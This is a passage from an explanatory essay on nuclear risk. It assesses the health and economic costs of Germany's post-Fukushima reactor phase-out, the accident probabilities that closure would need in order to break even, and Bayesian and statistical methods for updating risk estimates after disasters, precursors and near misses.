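To estimate this, Jarvis and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on about 4.5 million hourly records of individual power plants' output from 2015 to 2017. The model predicts how much of its capacity each plant uses in a given hour, based on the weather, the plant's fuel costs and other features, and the demand that renewables don't meet. They treated each border crossing as a power plant whose output is Germany's net imports there.

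They then ran the model twice for the years 2010 to 2017. In one run, the reactors closed on their actual dates. In the other, the ten reactors that closed by 2017 kept running at an average of 80 per cent of capacity, which left less demand for the remaining plants to meet. The difference between the two runs is the estimated effect of the phase-out.

By this estimate, Germany lost 53 TWh of nuclear electricity a year. Hard-coal plants produced 28.5 TWh more than they otherwise would have, gas plants produced 8.3 TWh more, and net imports were 10.2 TWh higher. Most of the rest came from lignite, a low-grade and especially dirty coal. Carbon dioxide emissions were 36 million tonnes a year higher, or 13 per cent.

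Jarvis and colleagues multiplied each plant's extra output by its emission rates and by published estimates of the harm per tonne of pollution. They estimated about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution, which they valued at $8.7 billion, using $7.9 million per life. Climate damage added $1.8 billion, at $50 per tonne of carbon dioxide. Higher operating costs added $1.6 billion and non-fatal illness $0.2 billion. They subtracted $0.2 billion for lower accident risk and less nuclear waste, which left a net cost of about $12 billion a year.

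When averaged over a year, the model's predictions explain 93 per cent of the variation between plants in new data, but the method gives no standard errors. The model also seems to overestimate how much the closed reactors would have produced. Two of the first eight, Brunsbüttel and Krümmel, had produced almost nothing since 2007 because of technical problems. In a simpler before-and-after comparison, Jarvis and colleagues found that nuclear output fell by about 5 GW in March 2011. Running at 80 per cent of capacity, all eight reactors would have produced 6.7 GW, and the six working ones about 5 GW. Unless the two idle reactors would soon have returned to service, the model overstates the output lost in the first closures by about a third.

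The health figures are less certain than the electricity figures. Jarvis and colleagues based their estimates of the damage from each plant's pollution partly on *Last Gasp*, a 2018 report by groups campaigning against coal. They also made a separate estimate by linking plants' output to readings at nearby air-quality monitors, then using a large European study of pollution and mortality. That gave $4.3 billion a year, or about 540 deaths at the same value per life. This figure may be too low, because it covers only people living within 20 kilometres of a plant and fine particles travel much further.

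### Why the published estimate is lower

The journal version, published three years later (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022), estimates the cost at €3 to €8 billion a year. Some of the fall comes from the change of currency, since the earlier estimate of $12.2 billion was worth about €10.8 billion in 2017. Deschenes (2022) explains in *Out of phase* that the analysis also changed, and now covers the years to 2019 and allows for the possibility that the phase-out itself sped up investment in renewables.

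Renewables alone probably can't explain a fall to €3 billion. When Jarvis and colleagues tested that possibility in the working paper, the estimated cost fell only from $12.2 billion to $10.4 billion. Other assumptions mattered more. Valuing a life at $3 million, as one international estimate does, lowered the total to $6.4 billion, and using the air-monitor method would have lowered it to about $7.8 billion. By rough arithmetic, all three changes together give about $4 billion, or €3.7 billion, which is near the bottom of the published range. The range may not have been produced this way, but the calculation shows that reasonable choices can change the estimate by a factor of three.

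The figure of 1,100 deaths a year, which journalists and campaigners still quote, comes from the working paper. Neither the abstract of the published article nor Deschenes's summary gives a number of deaths. Readers can't calculate one from the €3 billion cost either, because a lower cost could reflect fewer deaths or a lower value placed on each one.

Later estimates vary even more. Pineda, Núñez-Mujica and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, put the total at 5,800 avoidable deaths since 2011, or roughly 480 a year. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), by the campaign group WePlanet, gives 24,000, or about 1,600 a year. Nobody can identify the individual victims. The totals come from multiplying a small increase in risk per person by millions of people, so a modest change in the assumed risk changes the total a great deal.

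A critic of the 2011 decision must also show that the government could have foreseen these deaths. It could have made a fair guess from Markandya and Wilkinson's *Electricity generation and health* (2007), which estimated that air pollution from European coal plants killed about 25 people per TWh, with a range from about six to 98. At that rate, 28.5 TWh of extra hard-coal power would cause about 700 deaths a year. Officials did not know exactly how much coal would replace the reactors, but they could expect it to be a lot because coal and gas plants were already available and new wind farms were years away.

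### How likely would an accident have to be?

Suppose that keeping the reactors open brings a yearly probability p of a major accident, which would cost an amount L. If closing them costs C a year, closure pays for itself only if

p × L > C, or p > C ÷ L.

Jarvis and colleagues cite a Japanese estimate of 35 to 80 trillion yen over 40 years for the cost of the Fukushima accident, or roughly €290 to €660 billion, which gives some idea of L, the loss from a major accident. If we take L as €500 billion for illustration, and use the published cost of closure of €3 to €8 billion a year, closure is worth its cost only if it lowers the yearly probability of a major accident by at least 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points. Spread over ten reactors, that is 0.06 to 0.16 points each, or one major accident in every 600 to 1,700 years of operating a reactor.

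The historical record suggests a much lower risk. Jarvis and colleagues cite a study by Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, who estimated a 50 per cent chance of an accident at least as bad as Fukushima somewhere in the world every 60 to 150 years. At a constant rate, that is about 0.5 to 1.2 per cent a year. Averaged over around 440 operating reactors, it is 0.001 to 0.003 per cent per reactor a year. The German reactors would have had to be about 20 to 150 times as dangerous as the average reactor for closure to break even.

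A cruder estimate is more favourable to the government. By the spring of 2011 the world's reactors had operated for about 14,000 reactor-years and had suffered two accidents at the top of the international severity scale, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is a rate of 0.014 per cent per reactor-year, and the break-even figures are still four to 11 times higher. With only two events, the true rate could be a good deal higher, but even the top of the 95 per cent confidence interval, about 0.05 per cent, is slightly below the lowest break-even figure.

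The answer also depends on how large a loss an accident is assumed to cause. A German accident could have been worse than Fukushima, because the wind carried most of Fukushima's fallout out to sea, and several German reactors stood close to large cities. The table gives the break-even probabilities for four sizes of loss.

| Loss from one accident | Yearly probability for ten reactors together | Yearly probability for each reactor |
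|---|---|---|
| €200 billion | 1.5–4% | 0.15–0.4% |
| €500 billion | 0.6–1.6% | 0.06–0.16% |
| €1 trillion | 0.3–0.8% | 0.03–0.08% |
| €5 trillion | 0.06–0.16% | 0.006–0.016% |

At the crude historical rate, closure is worth its cost only if an accident would cost at least about €2 trillion, most of Germany's yearly economic output at the time. At the highest rate implied by Wheatley and his co-authors, the loss would have to exceed €11 trillion. Some German worst-case estimates reach several trillion euros, but they describe the most damaging accident imaginable in the worst possible weather, so it is a mistake to combine them with the frequency of all major accidents.

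A government might reasonably give extra weight to avoiding a catastrophe, beyond its expected cost. But counting every euro lost in a catastrophe twice only halves the break-even probabilities. At the accident rates estimated by Wheatley and his co-authors, the phase-out would break even only if the government counted each euro at least 20 times. The London transport survey described earlier suggests that few people want such a weighting when they consider the choice calmly.

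In a similar calculation using their older, higher cost, Jarvis and colleagues compared $250 billion in costs over 21 years with an accident costing $750 billion. They found that for the phase-out to break even, the chance of such an accident in that period would have to be one in three. The lower published cost makes the phase-out look less bad, but doesn't change the conclusion.

### The case for the government

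The best defence of the phase-out is that the government mostly went back to an earlier plan. Under the 2002 law, most of the eight reactors would have used up their allowances by about 2013, and the last of the other nine would have closed at about the same time as they eventually did. Compared with that law, Fukushima brought forward the closure of some old reactors by a few years. The cost estimate of €3 to €8 billion a year is relative to a Germany in which the reactors ran throughout, as the 2010 extension would have allowed. Much of that cost therefore comes from the earlier policy, which a German government negotiated with the reactors' owners over several years, when there was no crisis.

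This is a good answer to the charge of panic, but it doesn't justify the closures. Returning to a bad policy is a bad decision if a better one is already law. The older policy was partly a reaction to the 1986 accident at Chernobyl, a Soviet reactor without the strong containment building that Western reactors have. If the 2011 decision was an overreaction, it may have been as much an overreaction to Chernobyl as to Fukushima.

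The government also had an ethical argument. In March 2011 Merkel appointed an Ethics Commission on a Safe Energy Supply. Its 17 members included scientists, politicians, church leaders, a trade unionist and the head of a chemical company. At the end of May it recommended that Germany leave nuclear power within ten years. Some members rejected nuclear power outright, arguing that multiplying probability by damage makes no sense for an accident whose harm has no clear limit in space or time, and that no generation may impose such a risk on later ones. Others were willing to weigh the risks of nuclear power against those of other energy sources. Both groups reached the same recommendation because they believed that Germany could replace its reactors with safer sources.

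The commission was right that acceptability involves more than expected deaths. People may reasonably object to a risk they did not choose, or one that could make a region uninhabitable for decades. The same objections apply to coal, since people downwind of a coal plant did not choose its smoke, and its carbon dioxide will affect the climate for centuries. The recommendation also depended on what would replace the reactors. In the years that Jarvis and colleagues studied, this was mainly hard coal, which kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does, even counting the major accidents. Germany could have accepted an ethical case for leaving nuclear power and still closed its coal plants first.

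Defenders reply that the phase-out made room for renewables. After the decision, the government raised its target for renewable electricity in 2020 from 30 to 35 per cent. Jarvis and colleagues arrived at the reduced figure of $10.4 billion by making the generous assumption that the phase-out caused all of this increase. But German law already guaranteed wind and solar producers a fixed price above the market rate, so they had little reason to wait for reactors to close. Without the phase-out, new wind farms could also have displaced coal instead of replacing lost nuclear power.

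European emissions trading gives a better reason to lower the estimate. Power plants in the EU need a permit for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and the EU limits the number of permits. If German coal plants buy more permits, companies elsewhere can buy fewer, so total emissions might not rise. But there were so many spare permits in the 2010s that the limit hardly constrained anyone, and the EU later began to cancel part of the surplus, so some of Germany's extra emissions probably added to the total. Even if none did, removing the whole climate cost from the working paper's estimate would leave more than $10 billion a year, because the main cost is local air pollution.

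Fukushima might also have shown that engineers' estimates of accident risk were wrong. The plant's owner had prepared for a tsunami of less than 6 metres, and the wave was about 14 metres high. If experts in a rich and technically advanced country could miss that, German experts might have missed something as well. This was a good reason to stop and check. It was a weaker reason to close the reactors permanently, because the frequencies used above come from real accidents, including those the engineers' models failed to predict. The next section covers the mathematics of how far one accident should change such an estimate.

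The government also had better evidence about German reactors before it made its final decision. At its request, the Reactor Safety Commission, a panel of technical experts, checked all 17 and reported in May 2011 that they were better protected than Fukushima against flooding and the loss of electrical power. The panel was more worried about aircraft crashes, because some of the oldest reactors had little protection against them. That might have justified closing those few or requiring their owners to strengthen them. But the law treated all eight alike, including Krümmel, which was several years newer than most of the others. The closures were therefore poorly matched to the hazard that caused the disaster and only partly matched to the weaknesses the panel found.

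### Japan's shutdown and the countries that upgraded

Japan had much stronger reasons than Germany to stop its reactors. It has frequent earthquakes and tsunamis, its regulator had just failed, and other plants stood on similar coasts. The authorities did not let reactors restart after routine inspections, and by May 2012 none was running. Unlike Germany, Japan then let reactors restart if they met stricter rules, which a new regulator issued in 2013. The first restarted in 2015, and 14 had done so by the end of 2024.

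Japan's nuclear shutdown after the accident did a lot of harm. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) found that electricity prices rose when imported fossil fuels replaced nuclear power, so households used less electricity and more people died in very cold weather. It estimated about 1,280 extra deaths in 21 large cities from 2011 to 2014. By comparison, radiation from the accident has killed very few people, although the evacuation and its aftermath killed many, most of them elderly.

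These deaths had a different cause from those in Germany, so the two estimates don't confirm each other. The German closures raised wholesale electricity prices by only about 4 per cent, according to Jarvis and colleagues, and did harm mainly through dirtier air. Japan's losses show that a pause can cause deaths, but not that its shutdown was a mistake. A regulator therefore needs to count the deaths caused by keeping reactors closed as well as those it might prevent.

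Most countries with nuclear power kept their reactors running while they looked for the weaknesses that Fukushima had exposed. EU countries carried out "stress tests" to assess how each plant would cope with an extreme earthquake or flood and with a long loss of power and cooling. French operators had to add emergency equipment that could survive such events, and the national electricity company set up a rapid-response force that can bring pumps and generators to any site. American regulators required similar portable equipment. These measures addressed the cause of the meltdowns, the loss of cooling after the tsunami knocked out the backup generators.

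The improvements were also much cheaper than the phase-out. In 2012 the European Commission estimated that they would cost between €30 million and €200 million per reactor. For ten reactors, that is a one-time cost of at most €2 billion, compared with an estimated €3 to €8 billion a year for the phase-out. Running German reactors for longer would also have required other investment, which one estimate cited by Jarvis and colleagues put at about €500 million per reactor. Including that brings the total to at most about €7 billion, or about one to two years of the phase-out's estimated cost.

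It is hard to say how much safer the upgrades made these reactors. No accident on the scale of Fukushima has happened since, but at the crude historical rate there was a roughly 40 per cent chance of that even without any improvements. The argument for upgrades is that they probably removed a good part of the risk for a small fraction of the price of closure, though only closure removes it entirely. A few countries, including Switzerland and Belgium, did decide to phase out nuclear power but let existing reactors run for years longer.

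### The German debate in 2026

The phase-out remained popular for years, with 81 per cent of people in Germany supporting it in a 2015 survey. But in April 2025 the broadcaster DW reported a poll in which 55 per cent favoured a return to nuclear power and 36 per cent opposed it. Opinion has clearly shifted, although the exact change can't be calculated because the questions were different. This shift is a problem for any argument that relies on what the public finds acceptable, because reopening a closed reactor is much harder than repealing a law.

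In March 2026, a day before the fifteenth anniversary of the accident, Chancellor Friedrich Merz agreed with the president of the European Commission that leaving nuclear power had been a strategic mistake. He added that the decision was "irreversible", according to Environment Africa Magazine (2026). His environment minister, Carsten Schneider, defended the phase-out the same day. In the German Federal Environment Ministry's *Statement by Federal Environment Minister Carsten Schneider on nuclear power* (2026), he argued that it had made the country much safer and that new reactors would take money away from cheaper wind and solar power. Schneider's argument about new reactors has little bearing on whether Germany should have closed reactors it had already built, though it may well be correct.

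Others think the old reactors could still return. In June a group of former plant managers wrote to Merz to ask for a restart (World Nuclear News, *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants*, 2026). They relied on a report, written with the help of a pro-nuclear group, which concluded that up to 14 reactors could be modernised. The managers acknowledged that the electricity companies have no interest in this under current rules, and all the reactors are at some stage of dismantling. The far-right Alternative for Germany is among the strongest supporters of a restart, while the Greens remain firmly opposed, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Merz's party has proposed studying whether the most recently closed reactors could run again, but has no concrete plan.

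Much of the argument is now about energy prices and Russian gas. Heatmap News' *Europe's Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026) describes Germany's reliance on Russian gas to back up wind and solar power as a bet that turned out disastrously. The gas crisis began 11 years after Fukushima, so it is weak evidence against Merkel's 2011 decision. It counts for more against the next government, which knew about the crisis and still closed the last three reactors in April 2023. According to Clean Energy Wire, Katherina Reiche, the current economy minister, said that Germany could have kept those three running for much longer during the crisis but missed the opportunity.

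## How much should one disaster change an estimate of risk?

A single accident can justify raising an estimate of risk by a few per cent or by a factor of 100, depending mainly on how much experience the old estimate was based on and whether the accident exposed a kind of failure nobody had allowed for. The number of deaths matters a great deal in deciding what to do next, but it is a poor guide to how often such accidents will happen.

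### Updating a rate after one accident

Suppose that reactor accidents happen independently and at a constant rate λ per reactor-year, which means one reactor running for one year. The number of accidents n in T reactor-years then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard one for counts of rare, independent events:

P(n | λ) = (λT)ⁿ e^(−λT) ÷ n!

Nobody knows λ, so an analyst starts with a prior, a distribution that describes which values seem plausible before the new evidence arrives. A convenient choice is the gamma distribution, written Gamma(a, b). It has a mean of a ÷ b and a density proportional to

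λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ).

Under Bayes' rule, the updated density is proportional to the prior density times the probability of the evidence. Multiplying the two expressions and dropping every factor that does not contain λ leaves

λ^(a+n−1) e^(−(b+T)λ).

This is another gamma distribution, Gamma(a + n, b + T), so the new mean rate is

(a + n) ÷ (b + T).

The analyst starts as if she had already seen *a* accidents in *b* reactor-years, then adds new accidents to *a* and new reactor-years to *b*.

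Suppose three analysts all expect an average of one accident in 10,000 reactor-years but have different amounts of evidence for that rate. One accident then happens in the next 500 reactor-years.

| Prior | New estimate | Change | Change if no accident had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma(20, 200,000) | 21 ÷ 200,500, or 1 in 9,550 | up 5% | down 0.2% |
| Gamma(1, 10,000) | 2 ÷ 10,500, or 1 in 5,250 | 1.9 times as high | down 5% |
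| Gamma(0.1, 1,000) | 1.1 ÷ 1,500, or 1 in 1,360 | 7.3 times as high | down 33% |

The analyst in the top row bases her estimate on the equivalent of 20 accidents, so one more barely changes it. The analyst in the bottom row bases his on the equivalent of a tenth of an accident, which describes a common state of mind about new technology. He thinks the design is probably almost perfectly safe, with an even chance that the true accident rate is below one in 1.7 million. But he also sees a 2 per cent chance that the rate is above one in 1,000, and the accident makes that possibility much more likely.

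All three would have put the chance of an accident in those 500 reactor-years at between 4 and 5 per cent, so an accident should surprise them about equally. Yet they should change their estimates by very different amounts. How shocked someone feels is therefore not much use for deciding how much to change an estimate.

Under the formula, each analyst's higher estimate should return to one in 10,000 after another 9,500 reactor-years without an accident, which the world's 440 or so reactors would accumulate in about 22 years. A repair that removed the cause of the accident would justify lowering the estimate sooner.

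An estimate based only on the worldwide count of top-level accidents would have doubled after Fukushima, from one to two in about 14,000 reactor-years. The comparison with break-even rates in the previous section already uses the doubled estimate.

### Which earlier experience counts

People who disagree about how strongly to respond to a disaster are often disagreeing about the value of b. Those who want a small response cite decades of safe operation, while those who want a large one reply that most of that experience came from different machines in different places.

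Experience from elsewhere can correct both complacency and alarm. In the earlier example of 1,000 towns with fuel depots, the estimated risk for a town that had one explosion in ten years would be 10 per cent a year, based on its own record alone. If the average risk across all towns is known to be 1 per cent a year, and risk varies between depots roughly according to a Gamma(2, 200) distribution, the estimate should instead be 3 ÷ 210, or 1.4 per cent a year. For a town without an explosion, it should be 2 ÷ 210, or just under 1 per cent, rather than zero.

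An accident can also change which past experience people consider relevant. *Learning What is Similar* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2018) models people who judge the probability of an event from past cases, giving more weight to those that most resemble the present one. These people also learn from experience which similarities matter, so a single precedent can shift their beliefs by more than adding one case to the count would.

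Suppose the accident happened at a coastal reactor, and coastal reactors account for only 10,000 of the first analyst's 200,000 reactor-years and one of her 20 accidents. If she now thinks that only coastal experience applies to coastal reactors, she is in the same position as the second analyst and should nearly double her estimate for them. This is sound if the sea contributed to the accident. But every accident site has hundreds of features, and someone who searches through them afterwards can find one to make the remaining plants look either dangerous or safe. It is therefore better to decide which plants count as similar before an accident happens.

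### Hazards that have not yet caused harm

When a hazard has never caused an accident, its observed rate is zero, but its true rate may not be. The rule of three gives a ceiling. At a rate λ, the chance of no accident in exposure T is e^(−λT). The highest rate that still leaves a 5 per cent chance of such a clean record satisfies

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = 3.0 ÷ T.

If no disaster has occurred, we can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is no higher than about three divided by the exposure. For a depot that has run for ten years without an explosion, the yearly risk could still be as high as 30 per cent on that evidence alone.

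Very strict limits therefore take a lot of exposure to confirm. The hospital drug pump described earlier had a limit of one toxic concentration in a million hours. To confirm that limit from experience alone, the hospital would need three million hours without a toxic concentration, or 1,000 pumps running day and night for 125 days. If one occurred, the hospital would need about 4.7 million hours in total. These figures are also valid only if the patients and conditions in the trial resemble those that come later.

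The rule covers only harms that somebody has defined and would have noticed. Estimating the chance of something new is harder. A standard method, the Good–Turing estimate, divides the number of kinds of event seen exactly once by the total number of events. If 30 kinds of incident appear exactly once in a file of 1,000 reports, the chance that the next report describes a new kind is about 3 per cent. But *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2019) proves that no method can estimate this chance to within a given percentage of its true value without assumptions about the pattern of rare events. Anyone who claims to know how likely an unprecedented disaster is must therefore be relying on such an assumption, and it is reasonable to ask what it is.

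### Adding to a count or revealing a mechanism

The gamma-Poisson formula treats every accident alike. In practice, investigators also find out what happened, and that can matter more than the count.

Suppose a nuclear plant has two backup generators, each of which fails to start once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 attempts. But if the generators share a basement, and flooding disables both one time in 1,000 when the plant needs them, they fail together about 11 times as often as the engineers calculated. After one flood, an engineer can inspect the basement, see that the calculation was wrong, and check every other plant with the same layout, without waiting for more floods to estimate the rate. The flood would be just as informative if it happened while the reactor was shut down and nobody was in danger.

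Even before the investigation, one accident can greatly raise the probability that a model has left something out. Suppose that engineers calculate a rate of one accident in a million reactor-years and are 99 per cent sure that their model is right. They put the remaining 1 per cent on an unknown flaw that would cause one accident in 1,000 reactor-years. Their overall estimate is then about one in 91,000. If an accident happens within 500 reactor-years, the probability of a flaw rises from 1 per cent to 86 per cent:

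(0.01 × 0.303) ÷ (0.01 × 0.303 + 0.99 × 0.0005) = 0.86.

Here 0.303 is the chance of exactly one accident if the flaw exists, and 0.0005 is the chance if it does not. The estimated accident rate rises 78-fold, to about one in 1,200. The change is this large because the engineers were so confident that the rate was very low. An accident that should be nearly impossible is much better evidence of a mistake in the model than of extraordinary bad luck.

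Nuclear engineers have learned from single accidents in this way. In their draft statistical study of nuclear accidents, *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) list several examples from an industry presentation. After operators lost control of an experimental reactor in Idaho, designers had to make reactors whose own physics slows the reaction as power rises. The 1957 fire at Windscale in England encouraged the use of several barriers against the release of radiation. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island led to control-room simulators for individual plants and new emergency instructions.

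Some experts conclude from this history that accident statistics are useless for reactors, because each accident happens to a machine that differs from the one before. Wheatley and colleagues reply that insurers face the same difficulty, since people and firms also learn from accidents. Yet insurers, they argue, still find stable patterns in their losses. Both points seem right. A repair can remove one cause of accidents, so old accidents with that cause should count for less. But engineers will not have found every other cause, and the overall record gives some idea of how many they tend to miss.

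The nuclear industry usually estimates risk with probabilistic safety analysis, which lists possible sequences of failures and assigns a probability and a loss to each. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) concluded that safety analysis largely underestimates the losses from nuclear incidents, and Wheatley and colleagues report that statistical studies have almost universally found that it underestimates accident risk. Practitioners object that many of these analyses deliberately leave out external events such as earthquakes, so critics are comparing a partial estimate with a complete record. This is a fair defence of the method, but it is also a reason to give such an analysis less weight as a prior, because an analysis that leaves out floods, for example, is weak evidence about the total risk at a plant exposed to them.

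A single accident can justify changing a limit at once if investigators identify the mechanism, the old model excluded it or gave it far too low a probability, and other installations could fail the same way. If they find a familiar fault that occurs about as often as the model predicted, the accident adds one to the count and the formula gives the right response.

### When a few disasters do most of the harm

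Estimates of risk depend on the size of accidents as well as their frequency, and size is the strongest reason to heed disasters. Suppose that leaks from a country's fuel depots kill one person a year, and that an explosion kills 1,000 people once a century on average. The long-run average is 11 deaths a year. But about nine decades in ten pass without an explosion, and the average in those decades is one death a year. In a decade with one explosion, the average is 101. A regulator who relies on the last ten years of data will therefore be too relaxed most of the time and much too strict just after a disaster.

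Nuclear accidents follow this pattern closely. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2016) covers 216 accidents and incidents from 1952 to 2014, at sites ranging from uranium mills to waste stores, and expresses the harm from each, including deaths, in dollars. The ten most expensive accounted for about 94 per cent of the total cost, and Chernobyl and Fukushima together for 84 per cent. An average of the costs up to 1985, the year before Chernobyl, would have left out more than four-fifths of the harm in the full record.

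The published version of the longer study, *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2017), describes the larger costs with a Pareto distribution. The chance that an accident costs more than x is

P(cost > x) = (u ÷ x)^α,

where u is the smallest cost in the data and α is between 0.5 and 0.6. At 0.55, accidents ten times as expensive are only about 3.5 times as rare, so they contribute nearly three times as much to the total cost. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed. When α is below 1 it has no finite average at all, and the observed average tends to keep rising as the record gets longer.

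Losses must have some upper limit, but the expected cost depends heavily on which limit is assumed. In their draft, Wheatley and colleagues calculated that nuclear accidents would cost about $1.5 billion a year worldwide if none could be worse than Fukushima, which they estimate cost $166 billion. If an accident could be ten times as expensive, they would cost about $5.5 billion a year. A disaster that convinces people that losses can be ten times larger than they thought should therefore nearly quadruple their estimate of the expected cost, even if the estimated frequency stays the same.

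The worst accidents may be larger than even a heavy tail would predict. Wheatley and colleagues call such outliers "dragon-kings" and think they occur when an accident passes a threshold and runs out of control. The four largest radiation releases cluster well above what the smaller ones would suggest, and *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) concludes that the largest nuclear accidents are dragon-kings. That conclusion seems too firm, because the test on radiation used 15 releases and gave a p-value of 0.04, while the tests on costs gave values around 0.1. The size of a release also doesn't correspond closely to harm, since the release at Three Mile Island is among the four largest but did very little damage outside the plant. If there is such a threshold, though, measures that stop small accidents from crossing it are worth far more than measures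 that make small accidents rarer.

The history of regulation after Three Mile Island gives that idea some support. After 1979 the median cost of an accident fell by a factor of about 3.5, but the tail of the distribution became much heavier. Stricter rules may have prevented moderate accidents while leaving the conditions for extreme ones in place. But the industry also began to report more small incidents, which would lower the median without making any reactor safer. And the heavier tail is due in large part to Chernobyl and Fukushima, two very different accidents 25 years apart.

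Forecasts from so few large events are unstable. In the forecast used in the previous section, Wheatley and colleagues estimated an even chance of another accident as costly as Fukushima within 60 to 150 years, but in a draft they had estimated 50 years. Their costs also include evacuation, fines and lost output, which depend partly on how governments respond, so a very cautious response raises the recorded cost of an accident. They also point out that they did not count the harm from burning fossil fuels instead of using nuclear power.

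### Are accidents signals?

In his 1987 paper on perceived risk, Slovic argued that people treat an accident as a signal about what may happen next. A train crash may kill many people and cause little lasting alarm, because people think they understand trains. A small accident at a nuclear plant or a genetics laboratory may cause great alarm if people take it as a sign that experts do not have the technology under control. On this view, an expert who judges the public's response only against the number of deaths overlooks what people think the accident shows about future risk.

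The mathematics supports part of this argument. An accident in an unfamiliar system should change an estimate more, because b is small and the chance of an unknown mechanism is high. For example, an official study in 1975 estimated one core meltdown in about 20,000 reactor-years, but American commercial reactors had run for only a little over 400 when the Three Mile Island accident happened. If the study was right, the chance of a meltdown by then was about 2 per cent, so it was reasonable to suspect that the study was wrong.

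But the same accident was also evidence of safety, because the containment building kept in most of the dangerous material. People had reason to raise their estimate of how often reactor cores melt and to lower their estimate of how much harm a meltdown does. A public that did only the first was ignoring part of the evidence.

Slovic's surveys also measured what people think an accident means. Respondents rated an accident as a stronger warning if the hazard was unknown or if they dreaded it. An accident involving an unknown hazard is a reason to revise an estimate of risk. Dread may justify stricter limits from the start, but it doesn't make one accident better evidence of how often others will happen. The argument therefore supports strong alarm early in the life of a technology, or while investigators are still looking for the cause. That support is weaker after thousands of reactor-years,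 or once an investigation has traced the accident to something that other plants do not share.

### Learning from precursors

Regulators can learn about rare disasters before they happen by studying precursors, such as near misses and equipment faults. America's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has done this since the summer of 1979. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the NRC set up its programme shortly after Three Mile Island but was acting on an earlier recommendation.

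NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* explains the procedure. Plant owners must report certain faults and incidents, and NRC staff first discard those that clearly matter little. For an incident such as a loss of outside power, they use a computer model of the plant to calculate the chance that it would have damaged the reactor core, given whatever else was broken at the time. For a faulty component, they calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. An event generally counts as a precursor if the calculated chance or increase is at least one in a million, as "important" at one in 10,000 and as "significant" at one in 1,000.

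*Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) describes ten precursors that the staff identified in 2024, nine from the 165 reports they reviewed and one from an inspection. One was a power loss at the South Texas plant in July, which had about a four in a million chance of ending in core damage. Several others involved backup diesel generators that had been unable to work properly for three months or more.

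Adding up these probabilities gives the number of core-damage accidents that the precursors would have produced on average:

expected accidents = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ.

If 100 precursors each had a one in 1,000 chance of becoming an accident, they amount to a tenth of an expected accident. Dividing that by the exposure gives an accident rate, which analysts can estimate even if no accident has happened.

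A count of precursors can mislead because some carry far more risk than others. American plants had 74 in the ten years to 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period since the programme began. But two of them accounted for about 65 per cent of the total risk, so each carried about 67 times as much as the average of the other 72. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* reports that the NRC evaluated 63,005 events and conditions from 1969 to 2005. Only 262 passed the threshold of a one-in-a-million chance of core damage, and three had more than a one in ten chance. One of those three was a fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama in 1975.

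The method also depends on the plant model. Precursors show how often the first steps towards a disaster happen, and the model supplies the chance of the remaining steps. If it omits a mechanism, every one of the calculated probabilities may be too low. For that reason it is useful that Hunter looks for new kinds of failure as well as trends. He found none over the decade, and no significant increase in any group of precursors, although the 16 diesel generator failures in the latest three years equalled the programme's record. (A later section covers how to decide when such a cluster should raise an alarm.)

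Sometimes a precursor reveals the missing mechanism before anybody is hurt. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the cooling water. An NRC annual report more than a decade later still listed this as the most recent "significant" precursor. The discovery hardly changed the statistics, but it was a good reason to inspect the lids of similar reactors immediately.

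Wheatley and colleagues argue that the nuclear industry as a whole still publishes too little of this information. French operators report about 12,000 events a year and classify 600 to 800 of them as significant for safety, but few appear in the international database. Without records of small events, nobody can calculate how often they grow into large ones.

*Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) examines how organisations with few incidents of any kind can still learn more from each one. They can study a single event in much more detail, including the decisions people made along the way and how different participants understood them. They can also work through events that nearly happened, or could have, almost as if they were real. For example, an airline that has never had a collision can study its near-collisions and ask what else would have had to go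 wrong.

March and colleagues also note that agreeing on what an event means can conflict with interpreting it correctly, and they do not claim that the methods they observed reliably achieve either. A detailed story about one accident can be persuasive and wrong. Investigators can reduce that danger by working out what else would be true if their explanation were right, such as wear on the same part at other plants, and checking for it.

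### Near misses that make people feel safe

A near miss is open to two readings. When a pilot narrowly avoids another aircraft, the event shows that aircraft can get dangerously close, and also that pilots can avoid a collision when they do. To see which matters more, write the rate of disasters as

r × q,

where r is how often a dangerous situation arises and q is the chance that the defences then fail. A near miss is evidence for a higher r and a lower q.

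Suppose that analysts expect one dangerous situation in ten years (the rate r) and a 10 per cent chance that the defences fail (q), with little evidence for either number. They use Gamma(1, 10) for r and treat q as if they had seen one failure in ten trials. After a near miss in the following year, their estimate of r rises from 0.1 to 2 ÷ 11, or 0.18 a year, and their estimate of q falls from 0.1 to 1 ÷ 11, or 0.09. The estimated rate of disasters therefore rises by 65 per cent.

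A near miss can also lower an estimate of risk. If people know from long experience how often danger arises but have almost no evidence about a new defence, one success by that defence can roughly halve the estimated rate of disasters. People are therefore sometimes right to find a near miss reassuring, but not when the defences had nothing to do with the outcome. If a cloud of gas failed to explode only because the wind was blowing away from a flame, the near miss shows that gas escapes and gives no reason to expect a helpful wind next time.

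Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, study near misses, in which chance helped to avert a failure. They argue that managers count these events as successes and feel safer afterwards, even when the statistical risk is unchanged. In one of their experiments, two groups received the same data on failures, and the group that was also told about earlier near misses made riskier choices.

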